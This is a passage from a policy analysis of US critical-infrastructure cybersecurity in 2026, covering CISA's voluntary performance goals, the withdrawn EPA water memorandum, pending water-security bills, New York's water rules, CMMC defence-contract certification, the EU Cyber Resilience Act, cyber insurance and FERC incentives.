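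The scans are also CISA's main evidence on whether organisations are following the goals. In January 2025 CISA (2025) published an adoption report on 7,791 organisations that were enrolled between August 2022 and August 2024. It inferred progress on six of the goals from the scan results, and found the largest effects in healthcare, water and wastewater, communications, and government services. WaterISAC, which had repeatedly urged water utilities to adopt the goals, passed the finding on to them in *Cyber Resilience* (2025).

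The report is reasonable evidence that enrolled organisations became safer in ways that a scanner can detect, but weak evidence that the goals were the cause. Organisations that sign up for scanning already care about their security, and CISA sends them a list of things to fix, which they might have fixed without ever reading the goals. CISA also had no comparison group, so it could not tell how much organisations outside the service improved over the same two years.

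CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, an earlier analysis, reported positive trends on two goals among nearly 3,500 organisations. All of them had enrolled before April 2022, so newcomers could not have changed the average, but the analysis still had no comparison group. CISA could build a rough one from its own records by comparing organisations in their first month of scanning with similar ones that had enrolled a year earlier.

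A scan cannot show whether a utility has an inventory or has separated its plant network from its office network, and it can find a login page without showing whether the page requires a second factor. The report therefore provides little information about the three controls that matter most here. It also covers only 7,791 organisations, equal to about 2.5 percent of the 316,000 that CISA expects its incident reporting rule to cover.

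### How voluntary goals gain force

Voluntary guidance can become binding when someone with power over an infrastructure owner adopts it. NERC's reliability rules were voluntary at first, and TSA's first pipeline directive required companies to assess themselves against previously voluntary guidelines.

CISA's own work has also spread this way. In 2021, as part of an order to federal agencies, it began a list of software flaws that attackers already exploit. TSA now requires pipeline companies to prioritize those flaws when they patch. TSA's proposed pipeline rule would do something similar with NIST's voluntary framework, which covers all of CISA's goals.

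Money can have a similar effect. When CISA launched the goals in 2022, its officials encouraged organisations to pay for the work from a new $1 billion fund for state cybersecurity, CBS News reported. The grant did not require this, so a state could spend its share on something else. Insurers already ask applicants about MFA, which gives an owner a financial reason to adopt at least that goal.

A regulator could not copy the goals into law unchanged, because CISA often qualifies them with phrases such as "whenever possible" or "when technically feasible". These qualifiers make sense in advice to a town with a 20-year-old PLC, but an inspector would need to know who decides what is possible.

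### Federal policy in 2026

The Trump administration has kept the goals voluntary. Its main step on infrastructure security in 2026 is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June. He gave CISA 30 days to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. He also told CISA to make security tools easier to get for states and for operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities. Where appropriate, these tools include "covered frontier models", AI models that the NSA's director judges to have advanced hacking abilities.

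The order also sets up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators can work together to find software flaws and distribute patches. Developers can choose to give the government early access to their models and help select the trusted partners that get access next. The order gives private infrastructure owners no new duties.

This would help most against attackers who use AI to find unknown flaws in firewalls and remote-access gateways, because defenders could find and patch some of them first. It would do less for the utilities attacked in July, whose controllers were reachable and often had no password. An AI tool might help an operator read a firewall's settings, but someone still has to visit the pump house and find the modem. CISA's 30-day period ended less than four weeks before those attacks began.

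CISA has also shifted its emphasis from preventing attacks to surviving them. In June its acting director, Nick Andersen, said major disruptions were inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*). CISA runs a resilience programme called CI Fortify, and CyberScoop summarises its new four-year strategy as "defend, harden, prevail".

The shift makes sense for a small water system, which can often run its pumps by hand, but it makes less sense for operators that can't run manually for long. Recovery also depends on some of the same basic work as prevention, since a utility can't restore a controller that is missing from its inventory.

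CISA has fewer people to help with any of this. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, have left since Trump took office (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Andersen planned to hire about 300. By September, roughly 250 candidates were waiting for clearance, and he was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

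The regional staff matter most to small utilities, because they can explain a scan result to someone who has never seen one. In June Senator Mark Warner asked CISA whether the cuts had weakened its support for states and localities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency and could mean 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*). That would be roughly two-fifths of the remaining staff. Congress decides the budget, and the White House budget director has said he is open to re-staffing the agency.

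The problems include a lack of guidance as well as money. GAO reported in 2026 that CISA had never issued guidance to the agencies responsible for each sector on how to work together on operational technology (OT) risks.

### A binding directive for federal agencies

On 6 October 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asked CISA to go beyond guidance and issue a binding operational directive, which is an order to civilian federal agencies. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reports that the coalition wants the requirements to match the performance goals. Agencies would start with default passwords, MFA, segmentation and backups, and would have to carry out the parts of earlier directives that apply to OT.

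Such a directive would not bind private or municipal utilities. Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* explains that the power comes from a law on federal information security, which lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue directives only to federal agencies. National security systems and some military and intelligence systems are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general counted 102 agencies subject to CISA's directives.

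Even those agencies often fail to comply. In December 2024, CISA ordered them to apply secure settings to their cloud services by June 2025. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that the inspector general found 88 of the 102 had not applied all the mandatory settings by the deadline. In February 2026, 78 still had not. Some agencies had left out MFA.

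The count is harsh because it doesn't distinguish an agency that missed one setting from one that ignored them all. The inspector general also wrote that compliance had not improved, although ten agencies had caught up. At that pace, the rest would need about five more years.

The inspector general explained that "there is no enforcement mechanism" for the directives. CISA can report an agency to the White House budget office and record the failure in yearly security figures, but it cannot fine anyone. The audit made no recommendations because the limit is in the law. It also cited a 2009 report on the department's control-system work that had already raised the lack of enforcement power.

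This finding weakens the coalition's case for a directive but doesn't defeat it. A directive sets a deadline and a definition, so auditors can count the agencies that missed the deadline. GAO used a similar check against written requirements to count the agencies with complete device inventories. Nobody can count the utilities that lack MFA this way.

Michael Garcia, the coalition's policy director, also expects private owners to learn from a directive what to demand from their suppliers. That is plausible, since federal agencies use more than 8,000 buildings and buy heating, power and access-control systems from companies that also sell to everyone else. But this would take years and do little for controllers already installed. The coalition does not claim that a directive would have prevented the attacks on water systems. Its members include security companies, which could gain sales from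 a directive. CISA declined to comment, but Garcia, who worked there until recently, thinks the agency increasingly sees the need for one.

### The argument over voluntary goals

Supporters can point out that the goals cover a bakery's control network as well as a power station, and that most factories have no other federal baseline. CISA can also add a goal without a vote or a court case, and owners have no reason to hide their weaknesses from an adviser that cannot fine them. Woods and Seymour's preference for help over required controls also supports this approach.

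The strongest evidence for the critics' view comes from CISA itself. In 2025 it listed the same main problems as in 2022, including missing multi-factor authentication, neglected operational technology and small organisations left behind. It acknowledged that small utilities lag behind large ones in adopting the goals and often struggle to act on them, and it dropped some goals partly because few organisations had adopted them. Tatyana Bolton, the coalition's executive director, said of federal agencies that "guidance alone hasn't closed that gap", and they have far more support than a town utility. Greig reported that by October the coalition had counted hundreds of attacked water systems in at least 12 states, many with devices that CISA's goals would have had them disconnect or protect.

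Those attacks show that three and a half years of advice left many easy targets. They do not prove that the goals achieved nothing, because nobody knows how many utilities followed them and escaped. The Gordon-Loeb example suggests why so many targets remained. Good advice can stop an owner wasting money on useless products, but an owner who bears little of the damage may still be better off spending nothing.

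## Water utilities: a federal requirement that was withdrawn

In March 2023 the EPA tried to make part of this advice mandatory for water utilities without a new law, by telling states to check cybersecurity during their existing inspections. A federal appeals court suspended the instruction four months later, and the EPA withdrew it that October. No federal rule has replaced it, so the only federal cybersecurity duties for water utilities are still those Congress set in 2018.

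### The 2018 Act

In 2002, Congress first required larger water systems to assess their vulnerability to attack, and it revised the requirement in the America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) describes the current version. A system serving 20,000 people, for example, must consider deliberate attacks and natural hazards, and assess how well its pipes, tanks, finances and automated systems would withstand them. It must base its emergency response plan on the results, and review the assessment and plan every five years.

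The utility sends the EPA only a certificate that it has completed its assessment and plan, and the Act sets no minimum standard of security. If the assessment turns up a PLC with no password, the Act doesn't require the utility to set one. The EPA took at least 100 enforcement actions over these duties between 2020 and 2024, but it could only penalise missing or inadequate assessments and plans.

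The Act also leaves out most systems. The country has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which supply the same homes all year, and the assessment is voluntary for the 81 percent that serve 3,300 people or fewer. The remaining 9,400 or so serve 93 percent of customers, so the threshold makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people with the fewest inspections. But it excludes Braham, the Minnesota town whose treatment plant stopped in the July 2026 attack. No sewage plant has to do such an assessment, whatever its size.

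### The 2023 memorandum

State inspectors normally visit community water systems every three years to conduct a sanitary survey, which covers the well or reservoir, treatment equipment, storage tanks and pumps. On 3 March 2023 the EPA told the states that its existing regulations also required them to look at the security of operational technology (OT).

Industrial Cyber's *Water sector set to ramp up PWS cybersecurity using sanitary surveys* describes the procedure. The inspector would first ask whether the utility used industrial control equipment in any part of the system the survey covered. If it did, the state had to judge whether that equipment was secure enough to produce and distribute safe water. If the state found a serious weakness, it had to use its legal powers to make the utility fix it. The EPA also supplied a checklist based on CISA's performance goals.

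Sanitary surveys have no 3,300-person threshold, so the requirement would have covered towns like Braham. The EPA thought it could act without Congress because the states already employed the inspectors and could order repairs.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit to strike down the memorandum. Two industry groups, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, joined the case on the states' side. On 12 July the court suspended the memorandum while the case continued. Radhika Fox, then head of the EPA's water office, withdrew it on 11 October. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, Fox (2023) gave the litigation as the reason and encouraged states to keep reviewing cybersecurity voluntarily.

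### The legal objection

The first of the challengers' two legal arguments was about procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that creates a new duty normally has to publish a draft and take comments. It can skip this when it only explains an existing duty, which the EPA said it was doing. Its regulations describe a sanitary survey as a review of a system's equipment and operation, and a PLC is now part of both. A weakness in this argument is that states had been running the surveys for years without checking cybersecurity, and the EPA had not told them they were breaking its rules.

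The challengers' second argument was that the Safe Drinking Water Act gave the EPA no power to add cybersecurity to the surveys. The 2018 Act helps their case, because Congress had addressed the subject only five years earlier and had chosen self-certification, with no requirements for small systems.

The EPA withdrew the requirement before the court ruled on either argument. The stay was still a bad sign for the agency, because judges weigh a challenger's chances of winning before they grant one. The EPA could fix a procedural fault by starting again with a public draft, but only Congress could give it authority it lacked. A second attempt would be riskier now, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

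Kevin Morley of the AWWA later said the industry's case had centred on technicalities and the process the EPA used, according to The Record's *New York unveils new cyber regulations, $2.5 million grant program*. That is a fair account of the lawsuit, but the industry also had practical complaints.

### The practical objection

Sanitary inspectors know about wells and chlorine, but few have any training in computer networks. The Congressional Research Service notes the same doubt about newer proposals. Opponents also argued that the cost would raise customers' bills, security executive Dahvid Schloss recalls in TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*.

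In response to the first complaint, the EPA said that instead of using its own inspectors, a state could rely on an equivalent process, such as an assessment by the utility or an outside firm. For the second, it offered free risk assessments, training and expert advice, along with some funding.

These answers were only partly convincing. Self-assessment would leave a utility in much the same position as under the 2018 Act, although the state could at least order repairs. An inspector with a few hours' training could ask whether anyone can reach the pumps from outside, whether that login needs a second factor, and whether the password is still the one in the manual, although judging whether a firewall separates two networks properly takes a specialist. Cost is also a weaker objection to these basic checks than to network segmentation, because disconnecting an unused modem costs almost nothing.

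If the memorandum had stayed in effect, the first three-year round of surveys would have ended around March 2026, four months before the attacks. Some of the July victims would probably have removed their exposed modems, but others would have mistakenly told the inspector that they had none.

### The Senate bill

In August 2026, Democratic senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*. It would remove both legal objections by giving the EPA explicit authority and directing it to write minimum standards through ordinary rulemaking. The EPA would have to work with CISA, NIST and an advisory committee that includes utilities of various sizes, and could set lighter standards for small or low-risk systems.

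The EPA would also check compliance, unless a state asked to take over and showed that it had enough expert staff and equally strict rules. Inspectors would visit a representative sample of utilities each year, chosen partly by risk. Utilities serving more than 3,300 people would have to submit the cybersecurity parts of their assessments and plans, including a timetable for any protection not yet in place. The reviewer could reject a plan that fell short of the standards. TSA's reviewers approve similar plans for pipelines, but they have no such detailed minimum standards to enforce.

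The standards would cover drinking water systems of every size, including Braham's, but exempt sewage plants serving 10,000 people or fewer. The bill would also require a public report on the sector's progress at least every four years, which would be the first regular national measure of how many of these protections are in place.

In its *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), Schiff's office argues that existing law makes the EPA responsible for the sector's security but doesn't give it the powers it needs. It adds that customers already pay for attacks through ransoms and repairs. In response to the industry's earlier complaints, it says the bill has tiers for utilities of different sizes, lets states choose whether to enforce it, protects utilities' data and provides funding.

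The money is the least certain of these. The bill authorises $300 million a year for drinking water systems from 2027 to 2032, and Schiff's office lists another $300 million for wastewater. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, and Congress has never specified funding for two of the existing water security programmes that the Congressional Research Service reviewed. Even if Congress provided the full $300 million for drinking water, it would come to about $6,000 a year for each community system. The money is also meant to help utilities, so the EPA and the states would still have to pay for inspectors from other funds.

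The bill also sets no deadline for the standards themselves. It gives the EPA one year to write the rules for handing enforcement to the states and two years to choose its measures of progress, so a short-staffed agency could leave the standards until last.

### The industry-led body

The industry fought the memorandum but now supports compulsory standards, provided that the EPA does not write them. AWWA backs the Water Risk and Resilience Organization Establishment Act, H.R. 2594, which would have an independent, nongovernmental body develop minimum requirements. The body would be modeled on NERC, and the EPA would oversee it as FERC oversees NERC. The bill would cover water and wastewater systems that serve at least 3,300 people, so it would leave out Braham. Utilities would attest to their own compliance, and the body would monitor them.

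Supporters argue that people who run water systems know which measures will work on them, and that a national body would end the present patchwork of standards. Robert Powelson, head of the National Association of Water Companies, which represents private utilities, made this case on 12 November in *NAWC Statement On Passage Of A Comprehensive Cybersecurity Resolution*. He said that uneven preparation and the lack of uniform national standards leave too many communities vulnerable, and called for a "sector-led" organisation to develop enforceable standards. The statement welcomed a resolution by the association of state utility commissioners that Powelson said fits his group's plan.

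His members have less to lose from a mandate than a small town does. Many already have security staff, and they can usually ask a state commission to let them recover the cost through rates. His argument may still be right, but a town council might see the same standard differently.

The comparison with NERC is limited because water systems generally don't connect to one another. A grid company has its own reason to want strict rules for its neighbours, since their failure can black out its customers. A water utility that votes for a weak standard bears little of the resulting risk to others. This matters most if the body adopts NERC's system of industry ballots. But the Congressional Research Service points out that some individual water systems serve millions of people, so the case for a national minimum doesn't depend on failures spreading between systems.

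Setting up a similar body for water utilities would also be slow. NERC already existed when Congress acted, and its first binding security standards still took more than two years. The new body would have to organise itself, hire staff and win the EPA's certification before it could start drafting standards. Utilities, and ultimately their customers, would presumably bear its running costs, as electricity users bear NERC's.

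Both bills would create binding minimum standards under EPA oversight. They differ mainly in who writes the first draft of the standards, who inspects, and whether the smallest systems are covered. Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation*, a consultant's commentary, overstates the difference when it says the bills "point in opposite directions".

### New York's rules

New York's agencies published draft cybersecurity rules for water systems in July 2025, took comments until September and adopted the rules in March 2026, so nobody could repeat the complaint about procedure. Michaela Lee, the state's acting chief cyber officer, said New York could not wait for "stalled federal mandates", according to The Record's *New York cyber regulations for water organizations to take effect in 2027*. State officials call the standards the first in the nation, although New Jersey has required many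 water systems to have a cybersecurity programme since 2017.

*New York's New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations* (Copeland, Spencer and Ryan, 2026) describes the rules. The wastewater rule matches the basic controls more closely. Publicly owned sewage plants must have written procedures for MFA, password security and limits on default logins, and must separate or secure the links between plant and office networks. The requirements start on 11 March 2027, and the plants must certify compliance to the state's environmental agency every year.

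The drinking water rule gives utilities more choice. A community system serving more than 3,300 people must analyse its weaknesses at least once a year and build a security programme around the results. It must report any weakness it finds to the health department within 48 hours and at least begin to fix it within 120 days. The 2018 Act has no similar requirement to fix weaknesses. Systems serving more than 50,000 people must also monitor their networks and put a qualified person in charge.

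The draft rules exempted systems with no connection between their plant equipment and office or outside networks. Such an exemption gives a small utility a good reason to unplug its modem, much as the NERC standards give utilities a reason to keep substations on serial lines. However, a utility that has forgotten about a modem could claim the exemption in good faith.

New York's estimates show why operators of small water systems worry about the cost. The state put it at up to $150,000 a year for a system serving between 3,300 and 50,000 people. That maximum works out to about $45 a year per resident in a town of 3,300, but only $3 in a town of 50,000. An inventory alone could cost a smaller system $25,000.

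New York offers grants of up to $50,000 for an assessment and $100,000 for upgrades. The program started with $2.5 million, and in August the state awarded more than $9 million to 153 local projects, according to Heyward (2026), in *New York awards $9M to protect water systems after cyberattacks*. That averages about $59,000 a project, enough to help buy equipment but not to pay staff year after year. Officials accepted that ratepayers or taxpayers might have to cover the rest. They also said most water systems supported the requirements, partly because many had already taken some of the steps.

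The table compares the five schemes.

| Scheme | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who pays | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Act (in force) | Congress, with no minimum standard | Utilities certify themselves; the EPA inspects some | Utilities | Systems serving 3,300 people or fewer; all wastewater |
| 2023 memorandum (withdrawn) | The EPA, by interpreting old rules | State inspectors, or an equivalent process | States and utilities, with some EPA help | Wastewater; systems without OT |
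| Senate bill | The EPA | The EPA or approved states, by yearly sample | Utilities, with federal money if Congress provides it | Sewage plants serving 10,000 people or fewer |
| Industry-led body | An independent body, under EPA oversight | The body, using utilities' own statements | Probably utilities | Systems serving fewer than 3,300 people |
| New York's rules | State agencies | State agencies, partly through certificates | Utilities, with state grants | Drinking water systems serving 3,300 people or fewer |

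### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Neither of the two federal bills appears to have become law by early December. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Environment and Public Works, whose Republican chair, Shelley Moore Capito, called the attacks "frightening" but argued that utilities needed more resources. Willson (2026) reported in *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* that Schiff might try to attach the bill to a larger package before the end of the year. She attributed the impasse to nearly two decades of reluctance to impose new duties on the smallest systems.

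Capito's committee had approved a different measure, the Water Resources Development Act of 2026, a few days before the July attacks began. It would open several existing grant programmes to cybersecurity work, including one for resilience at $25 million a year, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). The Act would set no minimum standard, and the committee approved it unanimously, which suggests that it is easier to agree on money than on rules.

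In September, Representative Josh Gottheimer and a bipartisan group of House sponsors proposed a $100 million CISA pilot that would give infrastructure operators free access to advanced AI models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). The pilot would suit a city with security staff, but Braham would first need someone to use the models.

Schloss counted nine bills on water or infrastructure security in the current and previous Congresses. He said all those from the previous Congress died in committee, and he expected the rest to die there too. He thinks private groups have taken over the work. One of them is the Water Watch Center, which the volunteers of DEF CON Franklin set up with the National Rural Water Association. The association was one of the two groups that had fought the 2023 memorandum. Five security companies will monitor small systems' networks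 for intruders. The centre plans to cover 91 percent of community water systems, but it can only help utilities that agree to join.

Other states have moved more slowly than New York. In late September, Illinois lawmakers were still working on a bill to strengthen protections for local water utilities (Shea, 2026, *Illinois bill would strengthen cybersecurity rules for water utilities*). Elsewhere, the first response to the attacks was mostly to propose new funding (Teale, 2026, *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks*).

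New York's remaining duties for drinking water systems take effect on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

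## Contracts, product rules, insurance and grants

Congress is debating who should regulate water utilities, but owners already face pressure from parties that don't regulate them. Customers can require security controls in their contracts, and product laws can require manufacturers to build them into their products. Insurers can refuse to cover owners who lack these controls, and governments can help pay for them.

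| Route | Who acts | What triggers it | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | The Pentagon and its main contractors | Handling government information under a contract | For now, mostly the supplier itself | Protects data more than plant equipment |
| Product rules | Manufacturers, importers and sellers | Selling a product in the EU or UK | Mostly the manufacturer, with government enforcement | Leaves out most installed equipment |
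| Insurance | Insurers | Buying or renewing a policy | The insurer, mainly by questionnaire | Many small owners have no policy |
| Incentives and grants | FERC, federal agencies and states | An owner's application | The body that pays | Owners without staff seldom apply |

### Defence contracts

The Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) buys from about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Roughly three-quarters are small, and many are factories that no security regulator covers. The department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether suppliers meet security requirements that their contracts have contained for years. A supplier without the right CMMC status can't win a covered contract, so the department can require security controls without having legal power over factories in general.

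The level depends on the information a company handles:

- **Level 1** covers unpublished contract information, such as a delivery schedule. The company assesses itself every year against 15 requirements.
- **Level 2** covers sensitive but unclassified information, such as the drawing of an aircraft part. It has 110 requirements, written by NIST, which include MFA and an inventory of systems. Assessments take place every three years.
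- **Level 3** adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government staff do the assessment.

Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relies on self-assessment. Phase II, due a year later, would have required many Level 2 suppliers to pass an outside assessment before winning a contract. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase II and all later stages because of the cost to small companies (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). Suppliers must still meet the requirements and report their own results, and the department does a few assessments itself.

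Very few had passed an outside assessment by then. The department expected 35 percent of its suppliers to need one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, from around May 2026, puts the share certified at 1.4 percent. Infonaligy sells compliance services and benefits from alarm about the deadline, but its count is consistent with the 896 final certificates that the programme's accreditation body reported in February, according to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*. Most of the other 98.6 percent did not yet need a certificate, so the low share doesn't mean that they were insecure.

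People in the industry disagree about whether there were too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reports that experts called for thousands of assessment firms instead of the 103 then authorised. Bonnie (2026), in *CMMC Has Been in Enforcement for Months*, thinks there were enough for current demand. Both could be right, because demand was low. If all 76,598 companies had needed a certificate within three years, each of the 103 firms would have had to do about 250 assessments a year, or one every working day.

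The dispute over cost is harder to settle. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* gives the Pentagon's estimate that a first outside assessment costs a small company about $102,000, including staff time and a fee of roughly $31,000. The Small Business Administration puts the total at up to $594,000, but that includes buying and running the controls. Suppliers that handle sensitive information have been required to have those controls since 2017, so a company that has told the government for years that it complies can't fairly count them as a cost of the assessment.

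Small suppliers have a better complaint about large contractors, which, CSIS notes, increasingly demand CMMC Level 2 from subcontractors that don't handle sensitive information, in case they might later. These subcontractors then pay to meet 110 requirements when 15 would be enough.

Self-assessment has a poor record. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found that all of them broke the NIST requirements. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that suppliers' self-assessment scores were at a record high in August 2026, but that the suppliers themselves doubted them. The remaining deterrent is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly misstates its compliance. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and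 Prince, 2026) expects suppliers' own statements to face closer scrutiny while certification is paused. But these cases usually start only after an employee reports the company or an attack exposes it.

Even a full outside assessment would leave most factory-floor equipment untested. Suppose a machine shop makes brackets for a fighter jet. Its office server stores the drawings, so an assessor tests the server against all 110 requirements. A milling machine that receives the drawings counts as a "specialized asset" under the Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024). The shop must list the machine, show it on a network diagram and describe how it manages the risk. The assessor reads the description but does not test the machine. A paint line on a separate network that never handles drawings is outside the assessment.

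The scheme therefore gives the shop a reason to separate its networks, since a smaller protected area costs less to assess. But the shop could earn a certificate with a factory-default password still on the paint line's PLC. In September, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a conference that CMMC had never mentioned how to make a manufacturing line resilient, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. The scoping guide does mention plant equipment, but her main point was right.

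Davies wants the reformed scheme to address this. Her task force has considered clearer guidance and a narrower restart of Phase II, according to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of press reports by the security company Hive Systems. The department had approved neither by the end of October.

### Product rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the duty to secure a product on whoever makes, imports or sells it. The act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or network, even indirectly. OT Security Notes' *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a set of university lecture notes, lists PLCs, industrial sensors and control-system software among the products covered. A small utility with no security staff benefits when the PLC it buys is already more secure.

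Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. From then, new products must have secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, and their makers must provide security updates. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Starts 2026 Reporting Countdown*.

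These design rules apply when a product goes on sale, so a PLC sold in 2019 can stay as it is unless someone substantially modifies it after the 2027 date. Applying them to installed equipment would have required manufacturers to redesign or recall working controllers, many of which can't take the changes. Compliant equipment will therefore spread slowly. If a utility replaces its PLCs on a steady 20-year cycle, half of those in service in December 2037 will predate the rules.

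The reporting duty is the exception, because it applies no matter when the product was sold, even if the manufacturer has stopped supporting it, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for flaws, but once it learns of an attack on one, it has 24 hours to report it. It must also tell affected users. The owner of an old PLC may therefore get a warning but no patch, because the duty to fix flaws ends with the support period.

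Manufacturers will do most of the checking themselves. The Act requires an outside assessment for firewalls but leaves PLCs in the ordinary category, which manufacturers can assess themselves. National authorities can test products and order unsafe ones off the market. They can't stop a contractor from connecting a compliant PLC to a cellular modem, and a missing firewall isn't a defect in the product.

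The UK's rule is much narrower and easier to enforce. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers of internet-connected consumer products have had to give each unit a unique password that isn't easy to guess, or let the user choose one. An inspector can check for shared passwords by buying two units and comparing them. The product safety regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

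The UK rule covers home cameras and routers, so it helps a small waterworks that runs on a home router, but it doesn't cover industrial PLCs. A California law in force since 2020 isn't limited to consumer goods, but only public prosecutors can enforce it, and like the UK rule it doesn't apply to older devices. An industrial version of the UK rule would suit the problem well, since the Unitronics attackers relied on a password that was the same on every controller, but it would have protected only PLCs sold after it took effect.

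### Insurance

An insurer can set conditions at each policy renewal, usually once a year, which is far quicker than developing a NERC standard. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, insurers raised prices sharply and began refusing or limiting cover for applicants without MFA on email, remote access and administrators' accounts. Applicants usually answer a questionnaire, and some insurers also scan the applicant's public internet addresses.

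Some evidence suggests that this changed behaviour. In a 2022 survey by Sophos, a company that sells cyber defences, 97 percent of organisations with cyber insurance said they had changed their defences to get better terms. That could mean as little as a training course, but 64 percent said they had brought in new technology or services, which is stronger evidence. The survey does not show how many would have done so anyway after reading about ransomware.

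Applicants may also answer questionnaires incorrectly. In July 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer hit by ransomware. The company had said it used MFA for remote and administrative access, but Travelers said it used MFA only on its firewall. Within weeks the two sides agreed to void the policy, so the manufacturer had no cover for the attack. The Canadian city of Hamilton also had no cover for a ransomware attack in February 2024. Its insurer refused to pay because the city had not finished introducing MFA, and the attack cost the city about C$18 million.

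These cases give other policyholders a strong reason to answer carefully. In many US states, an insurer can cancel a policy over an untrue answer that affected its decision, even if the applicant made an honest mistake. But the insurer typically finds the error only after the attack, when the control can no longer help.

Even a careful utility may not be insured against the worst attacks. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks. Insurers also commonly exclude losses from failures of outside infrastructure such as power and telecoms.

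Many small utilities have no cyber insurance. There seems to be no national count of insured water systems, but GAO reported in 2021 that 47 percent of one large broker's clients had bought cyber cover by 2020. The share is probably lower among small public utilities, because a broker's clients tend to be larger companies. A town also has little incentive to buy insurance if it would bear little of the damage from an attack.

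### FERC's incentive for electric utilities

FERC has tried to make security spending more profitable. Under a rule it issued in April 2023, a utility can treat approved security expenses as an asset and earn a return on them for up to five years, according to FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives*. This addresses the complaint that utilities earn a return on equipment but not on the staff who monitor it. To qualify, the spending must materially improve security and must not already be required by a law or standard.

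By September 2024, 17 months later, no utility had applied. Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024) attributes this to the small reward and the legal work. A utility that spends $2 million, writes it off evenly over five years and earns 10 percent on what remains at the start of each year would earn a total return of $600,000. To get it, the utility must make a complex filing that customers or others can contest, and a long dispute could use up most of that return.

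FERC has also pre-approved only two kinds of spending: joining a federal programme that shares information on threats, and monitoring traffic inside the network. The incentive stops when a measure becomes compulsory, and monitoring will become compulsory at control centres in October 2028. A utility that won approval for its control centres in January 2027 would therefore earn the return for only 21 months. Town utilities that only deliver power locally usually have no rates on file with FERC, so they can't apply.

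### Grants and shared help

Grants can support owners that profit incentives don't reach because they have no shareholders, such as local governments. The largest federal programme for this purpose, the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, provided $1 billion over four years. States had to pass at least 80 percent of the funds to local governments, and a quarter of the total had to benefit rural areas. States also had to contribute a share of the cost, which rose from 10 percent in the first year to 40 percent in the last.

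Congress provided the last of that money for fiscal year 2025. It has since passed short extensions of the programme's legal authority, which add no money to the fund. A separate Energy Department programme for rural and municipal electric utilities had $250 million for 2022 to 2026. That comes to about $18,000 a year for each of the country's roughly 2,800 public and cooperative utilities, which is not enough to employ anyone.

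New federal money is still at the planning stage. The June 2026 executive order told the White House budget office to assess which grants and loans could help operators use AI to find flaws, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation*, an opinion piece by a security vendor's chief executive. He suggests that the Treasury could encourage investment by letting operators treat security spending as capital. For a regulated utility, though, the rate commission's treatment of that spending matters more, and the Treasury doesn't control it.

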